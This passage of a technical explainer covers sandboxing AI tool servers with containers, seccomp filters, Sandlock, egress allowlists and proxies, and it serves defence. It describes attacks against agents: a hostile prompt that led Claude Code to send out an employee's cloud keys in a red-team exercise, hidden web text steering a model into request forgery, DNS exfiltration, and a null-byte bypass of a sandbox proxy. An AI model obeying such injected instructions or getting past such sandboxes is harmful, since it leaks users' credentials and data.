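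Writable folders can be just as dangerous when a program outside the sandbox runs what is in them. A server that can write to a user's home directory can add a line to the shell's login script. If it can change the host's configuration file, it can add a second server that the host will start without a container at its next launch.

### One sandbox for each server, or one for all

Putting all the servers in one sandbox is simpler and still protects the rest of the computer, but the sandbox must then allow everything that any of them needs. If the bookkeeper runs a mail server in the same sandbox as the server that reads invoices, a hijacked invoice server could take the mail password from the mail server's files or memory and use its network access. Separate sandboxes would keep both the password and that network access out of the invoice server's reach.

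Each separate container uses some memory and adds a few hundred milliseconds of startup time, but Bühler and colleagues point out that hosts can start several servers in parallel.

A kernel flaw can remove that separation too. Im demonstrated Copy Fail on two containers whose images were built on the same Python base image. The attacker controlled one, and the other was a hardened payment service. Because both used the same cached files, the attacker's change to a Python module also took effect in the payment service. Tool servers are often written in Python and are likely to share a base image too. For a server with access to a bank account or a company's source code, its own microVM is worth the extra memory.

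Errico and colleagues note that network isolation gives limited protection when one agent can talk to several servers, because the agent can carry data from one to another.

### Installation needs a sandbox too

The container above protects the bookkeeper from the running server, but not from code that runs when the server is installed outside the container. If she runs `npm install` in her own account and copies the result into an image, any installation script, like the one in the fake GitHub server, has already run with all her permissions. Python packages distributed as source code can also run their own code during installation.

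Installing the server in one container and running it in another solves most of this. Installation needs the package registry and a place to write files, but not the invoices or the key for ocr.example. The running server needs the invoices and the key, but no longer needs the registry. A hostile install script therefore has nothing worth stealing within reach, unless the user has passed in a password for a private registry. The script may still plant code in the image, which will later run inside the restricted container with access to the invoices but not to the rest of the computer.

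Using `npx -y` as the container's start command loses this advantage, because the server would need access to the registry at every launch and newly downloaded code would run in the same container as the invoices.

npm can skip installation scripts with the option `--ignore-scripts`. Some packages don't work without them, typically those that compile part of their code for the user's machine. The option also does nothing about hostile code in the package itself.

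A stranger's build file, the list of instructions Docker follows to make an image, is as suspect as the package. CNCF notes that attackers could exploit the 2025 runc flaws through mount instructions in such a file, so just building the image could have let them escape the container. A throwaway microVM is a good place to build it, since a few hundred milliseconds of boot time is short compared with the time it takes to download the packages.

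## How does system call filtering work, and what can it not see?

A container shares its kernel with the rest of the machine, and Linux offers programs in the container more than 300 system calls. A typical program leaves many of these calls unused, but each one leads into kernel code that could contain a flaw like Copy Fail. Seccomp, short for secure computing, is the Linux feature that blocks the calls a program doesn't need. It checks each system call a process makes against a filter, a short program that determines whether the kernel carries out the call.

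According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, system call filtering is a tool for building sandboxes and "isn't a sandbox" by itself. A filter can stop a hijacked server from reaching obscure parts of the kernel or starting a shell. It can't confine the server to one folder or web address, because the kernel doesn't give the filter file names or addresses to check.

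### How the kernel checks a call

Suppose a small launcher program starts the invoice server under a filter. The Linux manual page *seccomp(2)* describes the mechanism, which in this case works as follows:

1. The launcher sets a flag called `no_new_privs`, which stops it and every program it starts from gaining extra rights. Unless the launcher has administrator powers, the kernel rejects the filter without this flag. Otherwise a user could put a misleading filter on a program that runs as root, and the filter could report that the program had given up its root rights when it hadn't.
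2. The launcher hands the filter to the kernel. The filter can have at most 4,096 simple instructions. No process can remove it afterwards. A process can add more filters, but they can only tighten the restrictions.
3. The launcher calls `execve`, the system call that replaces the running program with another, and so becomes the invoice server. The filter stays in place and also applies to any process the server starts.
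4. Each time the server makes a system call, the kernel gives the filter a small record. This contains the call's number, the processor architecture, the address of the instruction that made the call, and up to six arguments, all as plain numbers.
5. The filter returns a verdict. If there are several filters, the kernel runs all of them and applies the strictest verdict.

"Allow" lets the call run. "Error" skips it and returns an error code, which a well-written program can handle. "Kill" ends the process at once. "Notify" pauses the call and leaves the decision to another process, the supervisor. "Log" allows the call and records it, so developers can find out which calls a program needs.

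The filter has to check the architecture because a 64-bit Intel or AMD processor can also run 32-bit code, whose system calls have different numbers. System call 11 frees memory in 64-bit code but starts a program in 32-bit code. A filter that allowed number 11 without checking the architecture would let a hostile server start any program.

### A filter for the invoice server

Docker already applies a default filter to every container, and a custom one given on the command line replaces it. To keep the default, a launcher inside the container can add a second filter just before it starts the server. In simplified notation:

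```
# 32-bit calls have other numbers and would slip past the rules below
call does not use the 64-bit x86 numbering    -> kill
# x32, a rarely used variant, numbers its calls from here upward
call number is 0x40000000 or higher           -> kill
# internet sockets only: 2 means IPv4, 10 means IPv6
socket, first argument is neither 2 nor 10    -> error
# no request queues shared with the kernel
io_uring_setup                                -> error
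# no access to another process's memory
ptrace, process_vm_readv, process_vm_writev   -> error
# starting a program: the supervisor decides
execve, execveat                              -> notify
# Docker's own filter still applies to the rest
any other call                                -> allow
```

This assumes the server runs as a single 64-bit program and needs no other kind of socket. The bookkeeper would have to test that assumption, since some libraries use local sockets internally.

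The filter can't simply refuse `execve`, because the launcher needs that call to start the server. In the manual page's example, a filter that refuses `execve` stops the harmless command `whoami` from running.

A benign server can solve the problem by adding its own filter after it starts, one that refuses all further launches. This protects against the malicious PDF, but a malicious server would skip that step. The "notify" rule works in both cases, because the supervisor can approve the first launch and refuse every later one. The supervisor only has to count launches, since the first comes from the launcher, before any of the server's code has run. The supervisor should run outside the container or under another account, so the server can't interfere with it. If the supervisor crashes, later launches fail with an error.

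The launcher must also start the server's interpreter directly, because `npx` and shell scripts launch further programs, which the supervisor would also refuse.

The fake exchange servers launched a second, hidden Python process to run their malware, and a rule like this would have blocked that launch. The attackers could have adapted by loading the malware into the original process, which requires no launch.

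### File names and addresses

To open an invoice, the server calls `openat`. The file's name is in the server's memory, and the server passes `openat` a pointer, which is the number of the memory location where the name starts. The filter receives this number but has no instruction for reading the memory at that location. It also can't read the network address passed to `connect`, because that argument is a pointer too.

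The filter therefore cannot distinguish opening an invoice from opening an SSH key, or a connection to ocr.example from one to an attacker's machine. It can allow or refuse all `connect` calls, or filter calls by numeric arguments, such as the socket type. Restricting access to particular files requires another mechanism, such as Landlock or the container's mounts.

Docker ran into this limit when it tried to block Copy Fail, a flaw that is reached through socket type 38. In a message to a security mailing list, Emily (2026) gave a short rule that refuses `socket` and `socketpair` when their first argument is 38. But Linux also has an older call, `socketcall`, which handles many socket operations and takes a pointer to their arguments in memory, including the socket type, instead of the arguments themselves.

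Docker 29.4.2 therefore blocked `socketcall` entirely, which broke many 32-bit programs, including Steam's command-line client and all 32-bit programs written in Go. Allowing the call again reopened the gap even for containers with no 32-bit software, because any process on a 64-bit Intel or AMD machine can switch to 32-bit calls with a single instruction.

Docker 29.4.3 handles the problem with AppArmor and SELinux, two kernel security modules. They check when the kernel creates the socket, whichever call requested it. On an unpatched machine where neither module is active, the `socketcall` route stays open. Docker's documentation still lists `socketcall` as refused, so it is worth testing before relying on that. The first rule in the invoice server's filter closes the route, but Docker couldn't apply that rule to everyone.

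### Memory that changes after a check

A supervisor looks like a way around the pointer problem, since it can read the paused program's memory and find the name or address there. It can then return a result of its own or tell the kernel to continue with the original call. Continuing is dangerous if the decision depended on what was in memory. Suppose a hijacked invoice server has two threads, which run at the same time and share the same memory:

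1. The first thread calls `connect` with a pointer to the address of ocr.example.
2. The kernel pauses that thread and notifies the supervisor.
3. The supervisor reads the address, recognises it and tells the kernel to continue.
4. The second thread, which is still running, overwrites the address with the attacker's.
5. The kernel reads the address from memory and connects to the attacker.

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race, and because of it the Linux manual page *seccomp_unotify(2)* rules out using notification to enforce security policy. A supervisor should let a call continue only if another mechanism would stop a dangerous version of it. A newer kernel option that restarts interrupted calls doesn't solve the race, according to the Linux kernel documentation. The supervisor has to check each restarted call again.

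The race doesn't affect the rule against later launches, because the supervisor refuses them without reading any memory. It doesn't affect the filters themselves either, since they can't follow pointers and the numbers they check don't change during the call.

### io_uring, a way around the filter

io_uring is a Linux feature for programs that make so many requests to the kernel that the system calls themselves slow them down. The program sets up a queue in memory shared with the kernel and writes its requests there, and the kernel carries them out. A request can open a file, create a socket or send data.

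Seccomp checks the call that sets up an io_uring queue, but not the requests in it. A server whose filter refuses `socket` could still create a socket through the queue. Jens Axboe maintains io_uring, and Axboe (2026), in *[GIT PULL] io_uring cBPF filter support*, explains that if filtering is critical, containers have had to refuse io_uring entirely.

Docker's default filter does block io_uring, though Docker gives a different reason, that attackers can use flaws in io_uring to break out of containers. Google (2023) supports this with results from its programme that pays researchers for working exploits against the Linux kernel. Over the preceding year, 60% of submissions used io_uring, and Google paid about $1 million for them. Every submission that got past Google's additional defences also used it. Google decided at the time that only trusted components should use io_uring. Researchers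 may have concentrated on io_uring because it was new and the rewards were high, so the 60% doesn't measure its share of the kernel's flaws. The figure is also more than three years old.

Linux 7.0 can filter the requests themselves, as Leemhuis noted when kernel developers merged Axboe's work. The kernel copies a request's data into its own memory before it runs the filter, so a second thread can't change the data after the check. Child processes inherit the filters and can't remove them.

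These filters still receive little information about each operation. The Linux manual page *io_uring_register_bpf_filter(3)* lists the type and protocol of a new socket and the options for opening a file, but no file names or destination addresses. The filters may eventually let containers permit io_uring for databases and other programs that need the speed. The invoice server only reads a few PDFs and then waits for a web service, so it doesn't need io_uring, and its system call filter can refuse it.

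### Allowlists and denylists

The launcher's filter is a denylist, which refuses certain calls and allows the rest. It would be weak on its own. Docker's default filter underneath it is an allowlist, which refuses every call not on its list. Docker describes it as moderately protective, and in practice it blocks only about 44 calls.

The Linux manual page strongly recommends allowlists. Linux keeps gaining system calls, and a denylist allows each new one until someone adds it to the list. For example, io_uring arrived in 2019, so a denylist written in 2018 would have allowed it.

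A hostile program can also disguise a call that a denylist refuses. The x32 variant, for example, gives familiar calls new numbers, so a denylist that covers only the old numbers will miss them. The program can disguise arguments too. A filter receives the first argument of `socket` as a 64-bit number, but the kernel uses only the lower 32 bits. If a rule against socket type 38 compares all 64 bits, a program can set an upper bit so that the rule no longer matches, and the kernel will still create a socket of type 38. The invoice server's rule allows only 2 and 10, so it refuses any number with an upper bit set.

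Allowlists break more easily. *Threadbox* (Alhindi and Hallett, 2025) points out that a Python program that only prints one string makes hundreds of system calls. An update to a system library can also replace one call with another. An allowlist doesn't protect against flaws in the calls it permits, and Docker's allowlist permitted the socket type behind Copy Fail until May 2026.

### Sandlock

*Sandlock*, which Cong Wang and Yusheng Zheng published in May 2026, describes a sandbox that combines Landlock, a seccomp filter and a supervisor. Its main design rule is to make each decision at the earliest point where it can be made reliably. The kernel enforces every rule known in advance, such as which folders the program may read and which system calls it may never make. The supervisor handles decisions that depend on the program's behavior at runtime, such as which address it tries to contact.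 If neither can decide without a race condition, Sandlock refuses the call.

To start a program, Sandlock creates a child process, which applies the Landlock rules and the seccomp filter to itself. The child waits until the supervisor is connected before starting the untrusted program. Sandlock refuses to run on kernels older than Linux 6.12, so the user never gets a weaker sandbox without knowing it.

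Sandlock avoids the race in `connect` by never letting the original call run. The supervisor copies the destination address into its own memory and checks the copy. It then obtains a duplicate of the program's socket and uses the copied address to make the connection itself. The program then has a connected socket, as if its own call had succeeded. A second thread can still overwrite the original address, but this doesn't affect the connection because nothing reads that address again.

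This doesn't work for `execve`, because a supervisor can't start a program in another process's place. To let the host application inspect a launch, Sandlock freezes every thread and process that could change the call's arguments in memory, reads the arguments, and then lets the call continue. If the system's settings don't permit freezing, Sandlock refuses the launch. The race returns if Sandlock misses even one thread that could change the arguments.

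Wang and Zheng treat the arguments only as a hint, even when they can be read reliably. An attacker can evade a rule against the download tool `curl` by copying `curl` under another name. The host can still use the hint to detect when installation ends and the untrusted program starts, and cut off the network then.

The supervisor can also capture changes to files for a user to review and then accept or discard. It limits the number of processes and the amount of memory a program requests. A program can get around the memory limit, for instance by growing its stack, so *Sandlock* recommends using cgroups, the kernel's own resource limits, to guard against deliberate exhaustion.

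Wang and Zheng suggest that a tool server could use Sandlock to run each tool call in a child process with its own rules. The server's author would have to build this in, so it would help with an honest but vulnerable server. To contain a malicious server, the host would have to sandbox the whole server.

### How Sandlock compares and performs

The paper compares Sandlock with other sandboxes for a developer's machine:

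| Sandbox | Approximate start-up | Control of system calls | Control of files | Control of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | 6 ms | Seccomp filter | Landlock and captured writes | Supervisor checks destinations |
| Docker, rootless | 300 ms | Default seccomp filter | Layered image and mounted folders | Separate network view |
| Firecracker | 100 ms | Not applicable | Virtual disk | Virtual network device |
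| gVisor | 200 ms | Its own kernel | Layered file system | Separate network view |
| firejail and bubblewrap | 30 ms | Seccomp filter | Mounted folders | Separate network view |

Only Sandlock has built-in rules for individual web requests, such as permitting downloads but not uploads. The table does not compare how strongly each tool isolates code. Sandlock, like Docker, relies on the host's kernel, and Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from its threat model. They recommend a microVM when hostile users share a machine.

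They measured Sandlock and Docker on a laptop-class processor with 8 GB of memory and reported no tests of the other sandboxes. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a trivial command, which took roughly 44 times as long in Docker as in Sandlock. The difference matters mainly to a host that runs each of a coding agent's commands in a new sandbox.

In another test, Redis, an in-memory database, handled 75,200 write requests a second in Sandlock and 75,500 without a sandbox, a difference within the normal variation between runs. In Docker, it reached about 76% of the unsandboxed speed. But this test used Sandlock's default fixed rules, which the kernel enforces on its own, so it gives little idea of how much the supervisor slows a program down.

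In a second test, which did involve the supervisor, two sandboxed programs sent each other a short message and a reply. The typical round trip rose from 20 microseconds to 55, compared with 19 in Docker. The extra 35 microseconds would noticeably slow a program that exchanges thousands of small messages with a local database, but not the invoice server, because a request to a web service takes thousands of times longer. The paper has no timings for programs, such as many build tools, that would open thousands of files while the supervisor captures their changes.

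Wang and Zheng ran ten checks on the Sandlock sandbox, and it passed all of them. It permitted reads and writes inside the allowed folders and blocked them elsewhere. It let a program connect to an approved address and blocked a connection to another address. In a chain of two sandboxed programs, only the one with permission could read a private folder. The last two checks confirmed that Sandlock enforced its limits on processes and memory.

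These checks show that the main features work when a program runs into them directly. They don't show that Sandlock withstands an attacker, because none of the ten programs tried to get around a rule or win the race that the supervisor's copying and freezing are meant to prevent. The supervisor is also part of about 7,000 lines of new code and reads data that a hostile program controls, so a bug in it could let the program escape the sandbox. The founder and chief executive of Multikernel Technologies, the company behind Sandlock, wrote the paper (Wang, 2026) and has a commercial interest in good results. An attack by outside testers would provide better evidence of Sandlock's security than more checks of the same kind.

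### What a hijacked server can still do

Suppose the malicious PDF takes over the invoice server in its container, with the launcher's filter and Docker's default filter both in place.

| The attacker tries to | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Start a shell or a downloaded program | The supervisor refuses |
| Read or change another process's memory with `ptrace` | The filter refuses |
| Load code into the kernel or mount a disk | Docker's filter refuses |
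| Exploit Copy Fail through its socket type | Both filters refuse, and 32-bit calls end the process |
| Exploit a flaw in a call the server needs | The filters allow the call |
| Run more code inside the server's own process | The filters don't prevent it |
| Open any file in the container, including every invoice | The filters allow it |
| Send data to any internet address | The filters allow it |
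| Give the host a false total for an invoice | The filters allow it |

The server already uses the system calls `openat` and `read` to read a PDF, and `connect` and `write` to send its pages to ocr.example. An attacker can steal invoices with the same four calls by reading every PDF in the folder and sending the pages somewhere else. He can also have the server write a false answer to standard output, which the host will accept as an ordinary result.

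The filter also applies to the whole server, so a small date-formatting library in the invoice server can make any call that the PDF reader can. Alhindi and Hallett describe the same problem in web applications, where every package has the permissions that any one part of the program needs.

A seccomp filter would also have allowed the malicious line in `postmark-mcp`, because an extra recipient changes the text of an email but not the system calls that send it.

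## How can a tool server be limited to the network destinations it needs?

Neither the container nor the system call filter controls where the invoice server sends its data, so a hijacked server can still send the invoices to an attacker. With an egress allowlist, the system blocks a process from contacting any network destination that isn't on the list.

Outbound limits matter most against theft, because a thief gains nothing from a stolen file until a copy reaches him. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a hostile prompt. The prompt told Claude to read the employee's Amazon access keys and send them to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 repeats. Because the instructions came from the user, the defences that look for suspicious instructions had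 nothing to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment would have prevented the theft, above all a block on the outgoing request. The exercise tested a single prompt on an agent, not a tool server, but such a block works the same way no matter who or what decided to send the data.

An allowlist can also block malware downloads. The fake exchange servers downloaded their password stealer from another host, and a list with only the exchange's address would have blocked that download. However, *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found that only some agents had even basic network filtering.

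### No network at all

Many tool servers work only with local files. A server that merges PDFs can run without any network and still communicate with the host, because standard input and output aren't network connections. Adding `--network none` to the bookkeeper's Docker command turns off network access. Linux then gives the server its own network namespace containing only a loopback interface, which connects programs on the same machine. The server has no route to anywhere else, so there is no need for a list of allowed destinations, which could contain mistakes.

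Even without a network, a program can still connect to a Unix socket in a shared folder, so the folders the user mounts must not contain Docker's control socket or any similar socket.

### Firewall rules on addresses and ports

The invoice server does need one destination, ocr.example. A set-up script can look up that name in DNS, the system that turns names into numeric IP addresses, and configure the kernel's firewall to drop packets to every other address. Anthropic's container template for Claude Code uses a firewall with allowlisted addresses, according to Formal's *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem*. The firewall applies to every program and protocol in the container, so it doesn't depend on the server's own code to enforce the limit.

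However, large services spread their traffic over many machines and regularly move a name from one address to another. A rule that lists the old address then blocks the real service and may allow connections to whoever has that address now. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes allowlists for AI agents in healthcare, suggests updating the rules periodically or using a controller that follows DNS. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents on the container platform Kubernetes, says address rules are insufficient for outside services and calls for rules based on names, which the networking software Cilium supports.

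Following DNS doesn't help when many sites share an address. A content delivery network (CDN) stores copies of its customers' sites and serves thousands of them from the same addresses. If ocr.example uses a CDN, an attacker can rent a site on the same one and collect the invoices at a permitted address. Preventing this requires checking the name as well as the address.

DNS queries can themselves carry data out. Suppose the attacker owns attacker.example and runs its DNS server. The hijacked invoice server looks up `total-4310-eur.attacker.example`. The office's DNS resolver doesn't have the address, so it forwards the query to the attacker's server, which receives the invoice total as part of the name. This is slow for a whole PDF but quick for a password. A resolver that answers only for listed names prevents this, as does a sandbox with no DNS at all.

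Port rules are weaker still. Landlock can limit a server's TCP connections to port 443, which HTTPS uses. That stops the server from connecting to an office database on another port, but Landlock doesn't check the address, so the server can still reach an attacker's machine that listens on port 443.

### A proxy as the only way out

A filtering proxy makes connections on a program's behalf and refuses those that its rules don't permit. To be effective, it has to run outside the sandbox and be the only exit. The bookkeeper could add these lines to her Docker command:

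```
  --network none \
  --mount type=bind,src=/home/user/ocr-proxy,dst=/proxy,readonly \
  --env HTTPS_PROXY=http://127.0.0.1:3128 \
```

The mounted folder contains only a Unix socket that the proxy listens on. Inside the container, a small relay program accepts connections on port 3128 and copies data to and from that socket. The relay must start before the launcher adds its system call filter, because the filter blocks Unix sockets. The last line configures the server's HTTP library to send its requests to the relay.

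When the server sends a page of the printer's March invoice to ocr.example, the request goes through these steps:

1. The HTTP library reads `HTTPS_PROXY` and connects to port 3128 inside the container. It does not look up ocr.example itself.
2. It sends the line `CONNECT ocr.example:443`, which asks for a connection to that name and port. The relay passes this on to the proxy.
3. The proxy finds ocr.example and port 443 on its allowlist.
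4. The proxy looks up the name, checks that the address is a public one, and connects to exactly that address.
5. The proxy replies that the connection is open. From then on, it copies bytes in both directions.
6. Through this tunnel, the server sets up TLS, the encryption that HTTPS uses, and checks ocr.example's certificate. It then sends the page and the access key. The proxy can tell how much data passes but can't read it.

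Suppose the malicious PDF has taken over the server, which tries to send the same page to attacker.example. If the server goes through the proxy, the request fails at step 3. The proxy returns a 403 (forbidden) error and records the name. It never looks up the name, so nothing reaches the attacker's DNS server. If the server skips the proxy and tries to connect directly to the attacker's IP address, the kernel reports that the network is unreachable. Any DNS query it sends directly also fails.

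The record of blocked requests is worth checking because the invoice server has no legitimate reason to contact any other host. A blocked request therefore suggests that the server was hijacked or that an update changed its behaviour. Docker's *Policies* describes a command that lists blocked requests for Docker's own sandboxes.

### Programs that ignore the proxy

The `HTTPS_PROXY` variable sends traffic through the proxy only if the program honors it. A hostile server can ignore it, but the lack of a direct network route still blocks the connection.

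Some systems try to enforce the list from inside the process instead. *enclawed* (2026), a hardening framework for AI assistants, replaces the connection function in Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. The new function checks each destination against the hosts an extension has declared. The check covers ordinary web requests, but an extension that manages to start a separate download program would escape it. The paper also requires kernel-level controls for classified work.

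Legitimate programs can also ignore the variable. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, most database drivers and plain `ssh` can't connect from its sandbox, even to a permitted host. Neither can anything that uses UDP instead of TCP, including the newest version of HTTP. Anthropic's workaround is to run the affected command outside the sandbox with the user's full access, which is a poor choice for a third-party tool server.

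A second relay is safer because it can connect to one fixed destination, such as the office database, and the server cannot select another. Sandlock's supervisor also avoids the problem because it intercepts `connect` and makes the connection itself.

### Request forgery and internal addresses

An attacker can misuse a server's network access without taking over the server. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), the attacker supplies a web address that he can't reach but the server can, such as an administration page inside a company's network, and the server fetches it for him. With a local tool server, the address can arrive through the model. For example, hidden text on a web page might cause the model to call a fetch tool with an internal address.

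*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, cites public reports of this flaw in two well-known servers, a web fetcher in the MCP project's own repository and Microsoft's Playwright server, which controls a browser. The browser may have the user's profile, so a forged request could reach sites where the user is logged in. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats, repeats an industry estimate that up to 30% of tested servers are vulnerable.

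Model Context Protocol recommends blocking these address ranges:

| Addresses | What a forged request could reach |
|---|---|
| Loopback: `127.0.0.0/8` and `::1` | Databases and other programs that accept connections only from the same machine, often without a password |
| Private: addresses that begin with `10.` or `192.168.`, those from `172.16.0.0` to `172.31.255.255`, and `fc00::/7` | Office file servers, printers and the router's settings page |
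| Link-local: `169.254.0.0/16` and `fe80::/10` | Devices on the same network segment and, at `169.254.169.254`, the cloud metadata service |

The metadata service gives a rented cloud machine information about itself, including temporary access keys. Only programs on that machine can reach it, and its older form answers any of them without a password. An outsider can therefore use a forged request to obtain the keys to the operator's cloud account. Padilla tested internet-facing servers for this weakness. The bookkeeper's laptop has no metadata service, but it does run loopback programs and connect to an office network.

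A simple text comparison won't catch every internal address. The loopback address 127.0.0.1 can also be written as `0x7f000001` or `::ffff:127.0.0.1`, and Model Context Protocol advises developers not to write this check themselves. A short allowlist avoids most of the difficulty, since a proxy that permits only ocr.example will refuse `169.254.169.254` however it is written. Syed recommends enforcing outbound limits in the operating system or container, independently of the server's own checks. The limits then still hold if those checks are missing or wrong.

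A malicious server can also use request forgery against the host. When a host logs in to a remote server, it fetches several web addresses that the server supplies, and these can be internal ones. A sandbox around the server doesn't help, because the host makes the requests. For hosts that run in a data centre, the Model Context Protocol suggests sending the requests through a proxy such as Smokescreen, which blocks internal destinations.

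### DNS rebinding and redirects

DNS rebinding is another time-of-check to time-of-use race, in which a name resolves to a different address after the check. The attacker owns a domain and sets its DNS answers to expire within seconds. The first lookup returns a harmless public address, which passes the check. The program then looks the name up again to make the connection and gets 192.168.1.1, the address of the office router.

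*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) lists DNS rebinding among the ways to bypass an allowlist that compares only text. The remedy is to fix the IP address before connecting. The invoice server's proxy does this in step 4 by looking up the name once, checking the address returned and connecting to that same address. An exact allowlist also leaves few people able to try the attack, because they would need to control the DNS records for ocr.example, whereas anyone who owns a domain could try it against a rule that allows any public website.

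Redirects cause a similar problem. A website can answer a request by redirecting the program to another address, and many HTTP libraries follow redirects automatically. A server that checks only the first address can therefore be sent to the metadata service. Syed advises servers not to follow redirects by default and to check every new destination if they do. If a proxy is the only exit, it also checks redirects to other hosts, because each one needs a new connection. It can miss them if it follows redirects itself without applying its rules again.

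Redirects and linked downloads also make allowlists longer than users expect, because a service may accept requests at one domain and deliver files from another. Docker's example of a strict allowlist for package downloads includes both `*.pypi.org` and `files.pythonhosted.org` for Python alone. If a tool server still fails after its user has allowed the obvious domain, it may need a second one, which the user can find in the proxy's record of blocked requests.

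### Rules for encrypted requests

A rule that allows connections to `ocr.example` allows every function of that site, including uploads to a stranger's account. A narrower rule could allow only `POST` requests to `ocr.example/v1/pages` that carry the bookkeeper's key. But an ordinary proxy can't enforce this rule, because the method, path and key are encrypted and it can read only the host name.

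A decrypting proxy inspects encrypted requests by using its own certificate authority, which can issue certificates for any website. The user configures the sandbox to trust that authority. When the invoice server connects to ocr.example, the proxy presents its own certificate for that site, decrypts the request and checks it against the rules. If the request passes, the proxy sends it to the real site over a second encrypted connection.

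A proxy that reads requests can apply rules specific to a service. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how the web version of Claude Code uses one for git, the tool programmers use to store and share code. The proxy checks the content of each git operation before it attaches the real access token. For example, it checks that an upload goes only to the configured branch. Anthropic later added a check for its own API that rejects an attacker's key.

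Decryption also helps against domain fronting, which exploits shared CDNs. A program asks the proxy to connect to a permitted domain, then names a different site inside the encrypted connection. If the CDN accepts the mismatch, it delivers the request to the second site. A decrypting proxy can compare the two names and block the request if they differ.

However, the proxy handles every document and key in readable form. Anyone who stole its signing key could impersonate any website to programs that trust that key. Programs that accept only one particular certificate will stop working. For the bookkeeper, the added exposure is small because the proxy runs on a computer that already holds the invoices. A company-wide proxy that decrypts traffic for hundreds of employees is a much more attractive target.

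Restricting only the HTTP method offers little protection, because a program limited to `GET` can still send data in the web address it requests. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts every `GET` request as outgoing data. It cites OpenAI agents that had permission only to read the web but wrote to a public wiki. Even a precise rule on host, path and key can't stop data from leaving inside a permitted request.

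### Anthropic's sandbox-runtime

Anthropic's open-source package sandbox-runtime implements the proxy design, and Claude Code uses it to confine shell commands. On Linux, the package uses bubblewrap, which creates namespaces without administrator rights, to run the command in a network namespace with no outside connection. A relay program, `socat`, carries the command's traffic to a proxy outside the sandbox. On macOS, the command has no separate namespace, and Seatbelt blocks all connections except the one to the proxy.

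The proxy checks host names and does not decrypt traffic by default. Its allowlist starts empty, and Claude Code normally asks the user when a command needs a new host. But in the mode that skips permission prompts, commands can reach unlisted hosts unless the user or an administrator has made the allowlist strict.

After a hostname matches the allowlist, the proxy resolves it and refuses the connection if the name resolves only to loopback addresses, link-local addresses or the machine's own addresses. Before Claude Code version 2.1.284, the proxy connected without checking the resolved address. It still allows listed names that resolve to private addresses, such as those on an office network, whereas Docker's sandboxes block private ranges by default. Anthropic's choice suits developers who use internal company sites, but an overly broad wildcard in the allowlist can expose more of those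 sites.

Users who want decryption and path rules can substitute their own proxy, but Anthropic's domain lists and address checks then no longer apply to traffic sent to that proxy. The package runs one proxy for web requests and another for other traffic, and a command can connect to either. If a user replaces only one, commands can still reach the network through the other, under different rules.

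In Claude Code, the sandbox covers shell commands, but local tool servers run outside it with the user's full access. The package can also sandbox a tool server, but the user has to set that up or run all of Claude Code inside the sandbox.

Researchers have published two flaws in the package's network enforcement. The first was that the package did not properly enforce the network limit if a policy listed no allowed domains, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025). Someone who left the list empty to block all traffic could therefore have had an open network. Version 0.0.16 fixed this in November 2025. The entry gives the flaw a severity score of 1.8 out of 10, which seems low for a failure that switched off the protection without warning.

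Aonan Guan, a security researcher, reported the second flaw, which affected wildcard rules such as `*.google.com`. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* explains that an attacker could request a name made of `attacker-host.com`, a null byte and `.google.com`. A null byte is a character that many programs treat as the end of a text. The filter approved the name because it ended in `.google.com`, but the operating system stopped reading at the null byte and connected to `attacker-host.com`.

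Anthropic says it had already found this flaw and shipped the fix in Claude Code 2.1.88 on 31 March 2026, three days before Guan's report. Guan objects that the release notes didn't mention it, so users couldn't know that their sandbox had been open to bypass since October. An exact rule for ocr.example would probably have blocked this trick, since the longer name doesn't equal the permitted one.

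Anthropic noticed a similar pattern across its products. Virtual machines, seccomp and gVisor held up, while an allowlist proxy it had written itself failed. Anyone who relies on such a proxy should at least try a forbidden connection from inside the sandbox after each update. That test would have exposed the first flaw, though not the second.

### Servers that need the whole web

An allowlist suits the invoice server because its one destination is known in advance. A general web fetcher, search tool or browser server can't use one, because the user may ask for any page. Kim and colleagues argue that a fixed list is either insecure or too restrictive for these tools, since fetching a public page is harmless unless the URL contains private data.

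The simplest precaution is to keep sensitive data and credentials out of such a server. The bookkeeper could run a web fetcher in its own container, with no mounted folders or access keys, behind a proxy that permits public websites and blocks the internal ranges in the table. A hijacked fetcher could then leak only what the model sends it, but that could include invoice contents if the model has read the invoices and puts their contents in a web address.

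Another approach is to approve destinations as they come up. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes a setup in which the occasional task that needs the internet goes through an inspecting proxy and requires approval. But frequent prompts lose their value. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests. In one of Claude Code's newer modes, Claude names the destinations a command needs, a second model reviews them, and a proxy opens them only while that command runs. A tool server usually runs for the whole session, so the host application would have to open and close destinations around each call.

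FlowSh, built by Kim and colleagues, decides whether to allow a network request based on what a program has read. It runs an agent's shell commands in a sandbox with a decrypting proxy and labels each file and website by who may see its contents and whether to trust it. A monitor in the kernel records which files a command opens. Before the proxy forwards a request, FlowSh pauses the command and brings that record up to date. One of its example rules blocks the request if the command has read both untrusted data and private data that the destination isn't allowed to receive.

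FlowSh needed fewer approvals than a permissive sandbox that required approval whenever it couldn't guarantee that an action was safe, but it also completed fewer tasks. On 17 office-type tasks, FlowSh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task and completed 7.9 percentage points fewer tasks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals and completed 9.7 percentage points fewer tasks. In a separate test without approvals, none of the 19 prompt-injection attacks succeeded.

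FlowSh works on shell commands, which usually finish quickly, and each command starts with the labels of the agent's current context. A tool server that kept running would accumulate labels. After it had read one private file and one untrusted page, the example rule would block nearly every later request, even those unrelated to the file. Starting a fresh process for each tool call would reduce the problem, but most existing servers are built to keep running between calls.

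## Who decides what a server may do, and can the rules be got right?

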